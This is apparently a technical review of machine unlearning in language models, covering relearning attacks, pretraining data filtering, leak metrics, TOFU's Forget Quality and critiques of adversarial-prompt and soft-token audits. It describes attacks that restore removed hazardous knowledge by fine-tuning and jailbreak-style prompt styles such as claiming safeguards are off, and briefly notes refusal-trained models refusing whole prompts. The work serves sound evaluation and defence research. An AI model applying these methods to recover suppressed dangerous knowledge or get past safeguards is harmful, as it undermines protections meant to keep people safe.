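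| Treatment | Before the attack | After 5 forget-set examples | After 10 retain-set examples | Loss regained with the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 62.4% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 47.4% | 52.7% | 66% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.3% | 57.0% | 80% |

RMU was easier to reverse than refusal training, which isn't meant to remove knowledge. With 1,000 harmless examples, all three models recovered fully. Ten examples can't contain the answers to more than a thousand questions, so most of the knowledge was probably still in the weights. However, Feng and colleagues show that even unrelated examples can raise a score by teaching a model something about the test.

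These results refute the claim that RMU removed the knowledge, but they don't show that RMU is useless on a hosted chatbot, the setting for which Li and colleagues designed it. Li and colleagues report that further training restored the cybersecurity score, and they state that RMU doesn't prevent relearning in open models. If a company unlearns before customers fine-tune its model, a customer can restore the knowledge with a handful of examples. The customer can't retrain the result if the company repeats the unlearning on each fine-tuned version before serving it.

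*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that the change is so shallow because RMU mostly alters the directions in which a model's representations vary most, and further training easily reverses changes there. The paper proposes a variant that alters the minor directions instead.

### Never learning it in the first place

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep the knowledge out of the model from the start. They made a list of technical terms from documents related to biological threats and flagged every training document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the total. In the stricter version, they discarded every flagged document. In the other version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents for the last stage of training and returned the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the training computation. They then trained models with 6.9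 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining documents.

The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues attacked them with about 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models given safeguards after training. Even without an attacker, training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid *circuit breaking*, one of the strongest safeguards added after training, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. The same training left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

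The budget was small in absolute terms. One attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which comes to about $136 at an assumed rental price of $4 per processor per hour. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run a hundred steps of training can run several thousand, but they argue that good training data would be expensive, citing the $200,000 cost of WMDP. The figure is weak support because Li and colleagues give it as the cost of developing the questions, while the biology texts used for training were published papers. It is unknown how much expert work an attacker would need to assemble truly dangerous data.

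Filtering the training data produces the retrained reference in advance, so it isn't unlearning, and a developer can't apply it to a model that already exists. A filtered model passes any test that compares it with the reference, however quickly an attacker can teach it the subject. That comparison is fair for the woman's posts, because the company is responsible only for what its model retained. But relearned material is as useful to someone building a weapon as retained material. For hazardous knowledge, the developer should therefore also set a limit on the model's score after an attack with the stated budget.

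Filtering seems to work for facts but much less well for behaviour. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small part of the training data, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to produce abuse. They also added documents full of false biology to try to confuse an attacker. This often raised the filtered models' test scores, perhaps because the documents taught them the test's vocabulary.

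The effect of filtering may grow with model size. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports on specialised biological models, which developers usually release with open weights. Filtering viral proteins out of the pretraining data made these models worse at tasks involving such proteins, and performance fell more in the larger models.

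### Adding resistance to filtering

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models on a filtered corpus and, after every 50 normal training steps, took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the discarded documents. They then measured how many tokens of medical papers an attacker would need before the model predicted such papers as well as a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

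| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

For the largest model, suppression during training multiplied the attacker's work by about 20, with little damage to general ability. RMU, which Glarou and Jaggi applied after training, added almost no work at any model size. But even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the tokens in the model's original training, and every model they tested eventually caught up. They don't claim that the trend continues in larger models or for dangerous subjects.

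Filtering alone failed after 0.10 million tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's study but withstood 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The models differ in size, but the studies differ more in how they measured failure. O'Brien and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance*, counted correct answers about particular facts. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the next word of a medical paper, which may improve simply because the model learns how medical papers are written. A claim that a safeguard withstands a given number of tokens is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test defined failure.

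For a model that already exists, distillation is an alternative. The developer applies an unlearning method such as RMU, then trains a new model from random weights to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. The new model doesn't receive the old weights, so it has no direct way to acquire knowledge that remains in them but doesn't appear in the outputs. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) tested this with languages and arithmetic, giving the new model as many training steps as the original. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites a finding that a model trained this way can match one trained only on harmless data.

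The method takes nearly as much compute as training the model again, so its main advantage is that the developer can reuse the original training text without finding every hazardous document in it. The evidence is also limited to small models and short attacks, with at most 500 million parameters and 500 steps of further training, according to O'Brien and colleagues.

Another approach, which takes less compute, is to train a finished model to withstand tampering. *Tamper-resistant training* simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that they gain less. The best-known version, TAR, was meant to produce safeguards that survive extensive retraining. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison, describing it as compute-intensive and delicate. They cite two studies in which it struggled against fine-tuning and also damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities.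 Tse and colleagues add that the tests used for such defences can make them look more durable than they are. A defence that withstands the attacks its developers simulated may fail when someone changes the attack settings.

Later tests have repeatedly overturned claims that removal is durable, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists tamper-resistant training and realistic tests of it as open problems. Filtering has the best evidence of durability so far, but researchers have tested it, like other methods, only against the attacks they thought to try.

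### Attacking the model before publishing it

Since an open-weight release can't be reversed, the developer has to test the model as an attacker would before releasing it. Tse and colleagues call for tests in which evaluators with full access fine-tune the model to bring out its most dangerous abilities. Questioning the finished model gives only a lower bound on what it can do. Fine-tuning gives a better estimate of what a capable team could extract, though a stronger team might still extract more.

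Tse and colleagues cite researchers who have already run such tests, adapting open-weight models for biological and cyber misuse and comparing the results with other open and closed models. The comparison matters because if people can already download an equally capable model, removing the knowledge from a new one protects very little. If the new model is more capable than anything available, releasing it creates the danger. Small increases can also add up over several releases, even when each release looks acceptable compared with the one before.

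A developer can also release a model in stages. Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then widened access and offered it through an interface, and released the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. The early stages let a developer find problems while it can still withdraw the model. They don't replace the fine-tuning test, because people using the interface may never try what someone with the weights could do. Z.AI also co-wrote the framework that uses this release as an example, so the account isn't independent.

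A developer that finds the knowledge is easy to restore can postpone the release, offer the model only through an interface, or retrain it on filtered data. It should also repeat the test after any substantial change to the model, because a new ability, such as tool use, could make a small remnant of the knowledge more useful to an attacker.

### When the knowledge comes back through the prompt

The strongest objection to all this work is that a model can use information it doesn't remember. A user can paste in a scientific paper or let the model search the web, and even after perfect removal the model can still reason about what it reads.

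O'Brien and colleagues tested this. They generated 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models lacked the knowledge to answer on their own, but they did well, much like the unfiltered model, when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to filtering stopped the models from using the abstracts this way, because circuit breaking disrupts a model's handling of the subject as well as its memory. But no model withstood an attacker who both retrained it and supplied the text.

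O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This is true when the answer is in the abstract, but less so when someone has the papers and can't follow or combine them, because a good model can explain difficult material. The objection therefore becomes more serious as models get better at searching and reasoning, and a test with short abstracts and a 6.9-billion-parameter model probably understates it.

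Removal still makes an attacker's work harder. They have to supply the knowledge themselves, which means knowing what to look for, finding correct sources, and noticing what is missing from them. A model that had the knowledge could point out gaps or errors unprompted. Some practical knowledge may also be scattered across many documents, with no single text to paste in. Nobody has measured how much these obstacles slow down a determined person, so a developer can't say how much harder removal makes the work.

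The operator of a hosted model can also partly control whether users reintroduce the removed knowledge, by blocking searches for certain material and watching for people who paste it in. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could use the same route deliberately. It would train its model without the dangerous knowledge, keep that knowledge in a separate database, and connect the two only for trusted users. A vaccine researcher with access would then get full answers, while other users of the same model would have to find the papers themselves.

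## Testing with ordinary questions and with determined prompting

Most published claims that a language model has forgotten something are based on its score on a list of questions. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% used one set of questions about the forgotten material and another about the retained material. They add that most unlearning papers state no threat model. A list of questions still implies a threat model, because whoever wrote it decided how the questioner talks, how often they ask and what counts as a leak.

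### A test of ordinary use

For the woman on the patient forum, the company could test its chatbot as follows:

1. Collect realistic questions. Past conversations are the best source, since staff who write questions from her posts tend to reuse the posts' wording.
2. Paraphrase each question several times and vary the format. Some users type only a name, while others ask for a short biography.
3. Add questions that mix forgotten and retained facts, such as a request to compare her with a forum member whose posts stay in the training data.
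4. Send every question to the complete service, with its filter and normal settings, and sample many answers to each.
5. Have people read a random sample of the answers that the automatic scorer flagged, and another of those it passed.
6. Put the same questions to the retrained reference. If that costs too much, ask the chatbot about comparable patients whose posts the company never had, to see how often it guesses a diagnosis correctly.
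7. Report the leak rate with its uncertainty, overall and for each kind of question.

The questions should also cover facts related to her illness, such as her clinic or medication. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) found that a supposedly forgotten fact may persist through related facts, and that the usual tests overestimate forgetting because they treat each fact in isolation.

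Treating every answer as independent can understate the uncertainty in a leak rate. Suppose the company asks 300 questions, samples 20 answers to each, and finds 30 leaks in 6,000 answers, a rate of 0.5%. If the answers were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.3% to 0.7%. But if all 30 leaks came from two questions, the company has found two leaky questions among 300, and another list might contain none or five. To account for this, the company can redraw 300 questions at random from its list, with repeats, and recalculate the rate, many times over. This gives an interval from zero to about 1.25%. Writing more questions would narrow the interval, but sampling more answers to the same questions would hardly change it.

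### Why one answer per question isn't enough

Many benchmarks use *greedy decoding*, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. This is convenient for researchers because it gives the same answer every time, but most chatbots pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. A supposedly forgotten fact that ranks second therefore never appears in a greedy test, even though chatbot users may see it often.

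Reisizadeh and colleagues, who presented their metric leak@k at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, designed it for this problem. Each answer gets a score *S* between 0 and 1 for how fully it reveals the forgotten fact. For one question,

leak@k = E[max(*S*₁, …, *S*ₖ)],

the expected score of the most revealing of *k* independent answers. If every score is either 0 or 1, this is the probability that at least one answer leaks. To estimate it, the researchers sample *n* = 200 answers. If *c* of them leak, the estimate is

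1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* answers from *a*. This is the share of all possible batches of *k* answers that contain a leak. With two leaks in 200 answers, about 10% of batches of ten contain one.

Reisizadeh and colleagues applied the metric to three benchmarks: questions about invented authors (TOFU), questions about BBC news articles (MUSE-News) and the biology questions in WMDP. The table gives results for 400 TOFU questions with the least restricted sampling. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO that prioritizes one of the two training goals, forgetting and retaining, over the other.

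| Model | Greedy answer leaks | leak@1 | leak@16 | leak@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 34.3% | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| After NPO | 19.0% | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| After BLUR-NPO | 9.5% | 10.9% | 37.3% | 55.2% |
| Trained without the forget set | 8.3% | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |

For NPO, the average leak rate hardly changes between greedy decoding and a single random sample, but sampling spreads the leaks across more questions. The 81% of questions that did not leak under greedy decoding leaked in 10.7% of sampled answers. This almost offset the drop in the other 19%, which leaked every time under greedy decoding but 62.4% of the time under sampling. A company that compared only the averages would miss that many more questions can leak under sampling.

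Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that current methods provide only an "illusion" of forgetting. The last row of the table weakens that conclusion, because even a model that was never trained on the authors often guesses right. NPO does worse than this reference at every *k*, but BLUR-NPO does better. Someone who receives 128 answers also can't easily tell which is right, unless they can check it elsewhere or the model keeps repeating it.

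The sampling settings matter as much as the number of samples. *Top-p* sampling limits the model to the most probable tokens that together make up a share *p* of the probability. With *p* at 0.2, leaks about the invented authors stayed nearly constant however many answers the researchers drew, even at a high *temperature*, which makes unlikely tokens more probable. Raising *p* to 1 exposed the leaks. An operator should test at the settings its service uses, and at the loosest ones if customers can change them. These tests are quick enough that operators have little reason to skip them. On a model with a billion parameters, generating 80,000 answers took ten minutes and scoring them took another thirty.

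Scoring answers is harder than sampling them. Many benchmarks measure how many words an answer shares with the correct one. In an example from Reisizadeh and colleagues, the correct answer is that an author predominantly writes historical fiction, and the model answers that she predominantly writes fantasy. The word-overlap score is 0.8 out of 1, although the model got the only fact wrong. Multiple-choice questions can instead understate what a model still knows. A model treated with RMU, the method that scrambles representations, chose a wrong option and then revealed part of the correct answer in its explanation.

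### Small changes to the questions

Thaker and colleagues assumed the weakest adversary they considered reasonable, a well-meaning person who asks coherent English questions on the benchmark's topic. They ruled out automated prompt searches and access to the weights. Even so, slight changes to the questions disrupted the behavior of several unlearned models.

One experiment used prompts that joined two questions from TOFU, one about a forgotten author and one about a retained author. A model trained without the forgotten author invented an answer to the first question and answered the second correctly, as it should. A model trained to say that it didn't know refused to answer either question. ECO, a method that uses a classifier to recognise questions about forgotten material, classified the whole prompt as harmless, so the model answered both questions correctly.

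Thaker and colleagues give only one example of the leak from ECO and don't report how often it happened. They did measure how answers about retained authors changed when the prompt also asked about a forgotten one. Both the refusing model and ECO gave much worse answers, mostly because they refused the whole prompt. Gradient ascent, which usually looks like the weaker method, was hardly affected.

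A similar test with WMDP replaced one wrong option in harmless multiple-choice questions with "SARS-CoV-2". The original model's accuracy generally rose, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out. After RMU, accuracy fell by nearly 30% in college biology and by 28% across all subjects. A biology student could trigger this failure without trying to recover unlearned knowledge.

A method can also score well on a benchmark with a fixed question format by recognising the format. Every TOFU question or answer contains the author's name, almost always in full, so Thaker and colleagues left the model's parameters unchanged and added a filter that refuses when it finds a forgotten name. It blocked every forgotten question in the two smaller versions of the benchmark and 99.7% in the largest, and never blocked a retained one. On WMDP, an early version of ECO seemed to separate dangerous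 questions from harmless ones perfectly, but its classifier relied on the word "college", which appeared in an introductory line that the testing software placed before many harmless questions. Without that line, the classifier was right only 37% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

An operator can guard against this by withholding some questions and question formats from the people who tune the unlearning method. For a hosted chatbot judged on ordinary use, the name filter may be a reasonable solution, but its score on TOFU doesn't show how it would handle a question that describes the woman without naming her.

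### TOFU and Forget Quality

For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors, so that no model could have been trained on facts about them before the experiment. GPT-4 built each author from assigned attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' professions, and wrote 20 questions and answers about each. A researcher fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 pairs, then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Fine-tuning another copy on only the remaining authors takes little compute, so TOFU provides a reference model never trained on the forgotten material, which large chatbots lack.

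*Forget Quality* measures how closely the unlearned model resembles that reference. It uses six prepared answers to each question about a forgotten author. One is correct, but worded differently from the training text, and five are wrong but follow the same sentence pattern. The evaluator calculates how probable the model finds each answer and takes the *truth ratio*:

*R* = average of P(wrong answer | question)^(1/length) / P(reworded correct answer | question)^(1/length),

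where the average is over the five wrong answers and the exponent corrects for the number of tokens. A low *R* means that the model favours the truth.

The evaluator now has one truth ratio per question for each model. For every value *r*, they compare the two models' shares of questions with a ratio of at most *r*, and note the largest difference. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test of whether two samples come from the same distribution, then gives the probability of a difference at least that large if they do. This p-value is the Forget Quality. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), the paper that introduced NPO, treats a value above 0.05 as evidence of meaningful forgetting, and *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) still treats a high value as a sign that the two models are statistically indistinguishable.

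A high p-value only means that the test found no clear difference, and a small test finds few differences. With two forgotten authors there are 40 questions, which give these values:

| Largest difference between the models | Forget Quality |
|---|---|
| 3 of 40 questions | 0.9999 |
| 5 of 40 | 0.919 |
| 6 of 40 | 0.766 |
| 12 of 40 | 0.054 |
| 13 of 40 | 0.029 |

The two models can differ by 30 percentage points and still pass the usual threshold of 0.05. With 400 questions, the same threshold allows a difference of just under 10 points.

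Forget Quality does not measure a leak rate either. The model generates no text during the test and only assigns probabilities to sentences it is given. The metric is a rough test of indistinguishability, and a model could pass it and still state a forgotten fact when asked.

### A high Forget Quality and a high leak rate

Gupta and colleagues, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, looked for models of this kind in August 2026. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on all 200 authors and applied six unlearning methods to copies of it. Two of the methods only change the prompt. The researchers left these two out of the attacks because their Forget Quality fell to 0.006 or less when the number of forgotten authors was increased to 20. The other four change the model: NPO, a simplified version called SimNPO, RMU, and AltPO, which also trains the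 model to prefer plausible false answers.

The attacks covered the 40 questions about two forgotten authors. A second language model rewrote each question in eight styles. These included claiming authority, pretending that the unlearned model's safeguards were off, and asking it to play a role, imagine a hypothetical world, choose from several options or complete an encyclopedia entry. If an attempt failed, the attacking model revised the prompt and tried again. A third model, fine-tuned on TOFU, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed. Gupta and colleagues counted any score above 0.2 as a leak.

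| Method | Forget Quality | Leaks, "direct" style | Leaks, multiple choice | Leaks, most successful style | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 77.5% | 47.5% | 87.5% | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 80.0% | 50.0% | 85.0% | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 80.0% | 45.0% | 90.0% | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 82.5% | 70.0% | 95.0% | 84.3% |

For comparison, they report 87.5% for an "unprotected base model". They also had the 40 questions translated into seven languages and put them to the four models without hostile wording. Of the 1,116 answers, 33 (2.95%) leaked. They conclude that good scores on standard tests don't establish robustness, and that hostile English prompts expose far more than plain questions in other languages. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), a public summary of the study from 30 November, also contrasts standard tests with "strategic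 prompts".

The first conclusion holds. RMU, the method with the lowest Forget Quality, had the highest leak rate in the quoted range, 84.3%, but the other three methods also leaked on about three-quarters of the prompts. The second conclusion, that hostile wording makes the difference, needs closer examination.

### Is the gap between two ways of asking or two measures?

The "direct" style is barely hostile, and an impatient user might type something similar. The one published example contains the original question, with instructions to answer "based on your training data" and give the full factual answer. Yet direct prompts caused leaks on 31 to 33 of the 40 questions, which is above the average over all eight styles for three of the four methods. The most successful hostile style caused leaks on only two to five more questions than the direct style. With 40 questions, a measured rate of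 80% is compatible with a true rate from 64% to 91%, so differences of this size are weak evidence.

If nearly plain questions already leak, hostile wording can't explain most of the contrast between a Forget Quality of 0.919 and a leak rate of 73%. The contrast more likely comes from comparing a p-value for prepared sentences with a judge's score for generated text. Gupta and colleagues don't report how often the same judge finds a leak when the original question is asked once. Retries may also have raised the direct results, so the rate for a user who asks once could be lower.

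Hostile prompting can still raise the measured leak rate. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) found leaks on 0% to 4.75% of TOFU questions asked plainly, and on 8% to 60% after an automated search for better prompts. Using the same judge for both makes the comparison fairer, but the model that wrote the prompts had access to the correct answers, which a real attacker usually doesn't. *REBEL* also didn't run the search on a model that had not been trained on the TOFU authors.

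The judge in Gupta and colleagues' study is another weak point. One of the researchers read ten answers without knowing the judge's scores and agreed with its verdict on seven. The ten were chosen to cover different methods and styles, so the seven agreements can't be used to estimate the judge's accuracy. Even if the ten had been chosen at random, seven agreements would be compatible with an accuracy anywhere from 35% to 93%.

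The judge made three errors. One model, asked about an author's parents, named an architect and a journalist instead of a florist and a game developer, and the judge scored this wrong answer 0.739. Another model wrongly said that an author wrote about computer programming, and the judge scored it 0.213, just high enough to count as a leak. A third model revealed the correct fact but added a long, repetitive disclaimer, and the judge scored it 0.190, just too low to count. A simple word count would make similar mistakes by rewarding familiar sentence patterns and penalising extra text.

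Gupta and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.924 between the judge's scores and word overlap as evidence that the judge works, but the correlation may only mean that the judge shares the faults of that measure. Maini and colleagues found that two models scored 0.36 and 0.44 on word overlap before they had been trained on any of the invented authors. A threshold of 0.2 on a score that closely tracks word overlap could therefore flag many answers from a model that was never trained on those authors.

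The study has no such model as a control. Some of the questions are easy to guess. In the most prominent example of a successful attack, the answer is that an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. Reisizadeh and colleagues' reference model guessed the right answer to 45% of questions within 16 attempts. That figure comes from a different model, judge and set of questions, so it can't simply be subtracted from 73%. Gupta and colleagues could have run the same attacks on the reference model they needed to calculate Forget Quality.

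Even the 87.5% is hard to interpret, because the paper never defines the "unprotected base model". The term probably means the model fine-tuned on all 200 authors, before unlearning, but elsewhere the paper uses "base language model" for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct before fine-tuning. If the figure came from that model, 87.5% would be the false-alarm rate, and none of the four methods would have leaked more than a model with no knowledge of those authors.

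The low figure for other languages has a similar problem. For the translated questions, Gupta and colleagues replaced the judge with word overlap and counted a leak if the overlap exceeded 0.3. A correct answer in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese shares almost no words with an English reference answer, and the measured rate in these three languages was exactly zero. The rate was highest in German, at 10% for all four methods. If the researchers compared the answers with the English originals, the result may mostly reflect which languages share words and names with English. They warn against treating the two rates as equivalent. The zero rate in Arabic is not evidence that a model won't leak the information when asked in Arabic.

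A better experiment would put the same 40 questions to the unlearned model and the reference, first plainly and then with hostile wording, with the same number of attempts and the same scoring. Suppose it gave these invented results:

| | Unlearned model | Model that never saw the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | 70% | 30% |
| Hostile prompts | 85% | 45% |

Hostile wording raises both rates by 15 points, so it brings out more guesses without recovering more forgotten material. The unlearned model is 40 points above the reference with both plain and hostile questions, so it already fails in ordinary use. If its rate for plain questions were 30%, matching the reference, the same hostile result would mean that it passes in ordinary use but fails against an attacker. Gupta and colleagues' data can't distinguish these two cases.

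### What verdict each threat model supports

Under an honest-compliance threat model, the four models have not passed. Forget Quality doesn't measure what users receive, and the results from the direct prompts are a good reason to expect leaks. Showing that the models definitely fail would require asking the plain questions at normal settings and having people score the answers. An operator with these results should hold back the release and run that test, which would take an afternoon for 40 questions.

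Under an adversarial-recovery threat model in which a single leak counts as failure, NPO and AltPO fail regardless of the judge's error rate. When a prompt claimed its filters were off, the NPO model repeated a training sentence about an author whose writing was shaped by his father's "artistic skills" and his mother's "sociological expertise". The AltPO model named the literary prize that another author had won. Nobody would guess these details from a name, and a model that never saw the authors would be very unlikely to produce the NPO model's sentence word for word. That sentence is therefore also evidence against indistinguishability, despite the Forget Quality of 0.919.

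The evidence that RMU leaks is weaker, even though RMU has the highest leak rate. RMU may well leak, but the published answers don't prove it. Of its three answers in the human check, two were wrong and the third contained only generalities that a model could have inferred from the question.

If the pass mark is instead a margin over the retrained reference, the study can't show whether any of the four passes, because nobody attacked the reference. The study also can't show which method is best. In *UnlearningSoup*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that small changes to a method's settings cause large swings in its results, and that settings tuned for one model often don't suit another. A developer who wants to use NPO has to test its own unlearned model, since neither the 0.919 nor the 72.8% applies to it.

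## Telling recovered knowledge from knowledge the test put in

Lucky guesses can inflate a leak rate, but attacks that retrain a model or optimize prompts by computer create a bigger problem because they can supply the answers themselves. If someone fine-tunes a chatbot on the woman's forum posts and then asks about her illness, a correct answer doesn't show that the chatbot had this information before the fine-tuning. A stronger adversary therefore doesn't always give a better test, because it may recover more of what remains in the model or teach the model more of what was removed.

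### Training on some authors and testing on others

Feng and colleagues looked for this effect in Phi-1.5, a small model released before the fictional authors in TOFU were created. They turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each of the 200 authors, fine-tuned the model on 100, 200 or 500 of them, and tested it on questions about authors left out of the fine-tuning. Learning facts about one invented author should not help the model answer questions about another, but its accuracy on the left-out questions rose significantly.

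Feng and colleagues attribute the rise to spurious correlations in TOFU. An author's name can hint at a birthplace, for example, and a model trained on a few hundred questions may learn to use such hints. Practice with multiple-choice questions could also explain part of the rise. So if fine-tuning an unlearned model on some authors raises its score on others, an evaluator can't conclude that the model had retained knowledge of them.

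The scoring method can also determine the result. After further training on the biology questions in WMDP, unlearned models regained the base model's accuracy when Feng and colleagues scored them by the most probable answer letter, A to D. The models showed no such recovery when scored by the most probable answer text, particularly after NPO.

### How many answers fit in a prompt

An optimized prompt seems safer as a test because it doesn't change the weights. Łucki and colleagues used Enhanced GCG, an automated search for a 100-token string that makes an unlearned model answer correctly when placed before a question. They ran the search on fewer than ten questions, and the resulting string raised accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to nearly 55%.

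Feng and colleagues compared the size of the string with the size of the answers. The model's vocabulary has almost 32,000 tokens, so choosing one token takes about 15 bits. Choosing one of four options takes two. With about 1,300 questions, this gives

capacity of the string = 100 × log₂(32,000) ≈ 1,500 bits,

correct answers = 1,300 × log₂(4) × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits.

So the string could, in principle, contain every answer that the model got right.

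The second figure is too high, because guessing already earns 25%. A model that knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 55%. It needs 520 answers, or 1,040 bits. An efficient code that tolerates errors needs even less. Information theory puts the minimum for 55% accuracy on four equally likely options at

2 − H(0.55) − 0.45 × log₂(3) ≈ 0.29 bits per question,

where H(0.55), about 0.99, is the uncertainty in a coin that lands heads 55% of the time. For 1,300 questions that is about 380 bits, a quarter of the string's capacity. On this count the worry is greater than Feng and colleagues estimated.

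But capacity is only an upper limit on how much information the string holds. A hundred random tokens also take 1,500 bits to specify and contain no biology. The search could only put in information it had access to, and the answers to ten questions amount to 20 bits. Anything the string held about the other answers had to come from a model. It could have come from the unlearned model, which would be recovery, or from the original model, because the search also favours strings that make the unlearned model's internal activity resemble the original's. The original model seems able to contribute only a little this way, since the search compares the two models on the same few questions, but the calculation can't rule it out.

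Feng and colleagues deliberately tried to put answers into a model. They trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the biology test until it overfitted, then optimized a string on that copy using seven questions. When they placed the string before each question to the original model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The original model had not undergone unlearning, so it had no removed knowledge to recover.

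The experiment shows that a prompt can raise a score for reasons unrelated to unlearning. It is weaker evidence that the string contained answers. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on these questions, so a string that encouraged that habit could explain much of the gain. Putting the same string before biology questions that the overfitted copy had never seen would help distinguish the two explanations. If accuracy rose as much there, that would indicate that the gain came from a test-taking strategy rather than from answers in the string.

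Another result suggests that such strings affect test-taking. With an Enhanced GCG string, accuracy was 53.9% when the model's most probable letter counted as its answer, but only 26.3% when Feng and colleagues judged the text the model wrote. Someone who wanted to learn biology from the model would have learned little.

### Soft tokens can force any text

Before a language model processes a token, it converts the token into a list of several thousand numbers. An attacker with the weights can adjust those numbers directly to create a *soft token*, which needn't correspond to any word. Researchers have used soft tokens to extract supposedly unlearned text, and have taken this as evidence that unlearning failed.

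Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, also ran the attack on models that had never seen the text. They counted the average number of soft tokens needed to force a model to answer a TOFU question correctly.

| Model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
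| Unlearned, by seven methods | 3.06–3.40 | 3.11–3.33 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. An auditor who tested only the unlearned models would have concluded that all seven methods had failed, and would have also failed a model that had never been trained on data about the authors.

The researchers also made models print random characters, which no training data could have contained. One soft token was enough to produce 150 characters, and ten produced more than 400. Each character came from a set of 94, so 150 of them hold about 980 bits. An ordinary token can carry at most 15 bits, so it would take about 66 of them to supply as much information as this one soft token. The attack demonstrably put this information in, whereas the capacity of a 100-token string is only the most that an attack could put in.

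The search also requires the exact text that the model is supposed to output. An auditor may have that text, but an attacker who already has it has nothing left to recover.

### Attacking a model that never had the material

The most direct way to tell the two apart is to run the same attack on the retrained reference, a control the recovery criterion already requires. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Dormant to Deleted* with small image classifiers, which take little compute to retrain. They had the classifiers unlearn 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. With several unlearning methods, accuracy on those pictures fell to about 50%, then climbed to nearly 100% after further training on the retained pictures alone. The retrained classifier got the same further training and stayed at about 50%. The further training evidently didn't teach the forgotten pictures, so the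 unlearned classifiers must still have held some information about them.

The comparison was useless for typical aeroplanes because the retrained classifier recognised almost all of them before any attack. An evaluator should therefore test material that the reference model gets wrong.

When the attack includes the forgotten material itself, the reference model learns that material too. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) trained models on the answers about 20 forgotten TOFU authors together with the retained answers. They measured extraction strength, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects how much of an answer the model can complete by itself.

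| Passes through the data | Retrained reference | After NPO | After RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.085 | 0.035 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.137 | 0.461 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.255 | 0.792 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.404 | 0.936 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.820 | 0.999 |

The result for RMU is clear after one pass, because the reference's score had hardly changed. NPO's result is less clear. Its score had risen by 0.74 by the tenth pass, but the score of the reference, which had no old knowledge to recover, had also risen by 0.31. *Distance Is Not Enough* describes the knowledge as eventually returning under every method. By simple subtraction, though, about two-fifths of NPO's rise could be new learning, while the rest is still evidence that old knowledge remained.

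The control can reverse a verdict, as an invented example shows. Two companies each make a model unlearn all the posts from a patient forum, then attack the unlearned model by fine-tuning it on other medical text. Each asks its models 400 four-option questions about the posts. Both base models scored 66%, and both companies allow scores up to 5 points above the reference.

| | Company A | Company B |
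|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model, before and after the attack | 26% → 58% | 27% → 40% |
| Share of the lost score regained | 80% | 33% |
| Retrained reference, before and after the attack | 25% → 57% | 25% → 26% |
| Gap after the attack | 1 point | 14 points |

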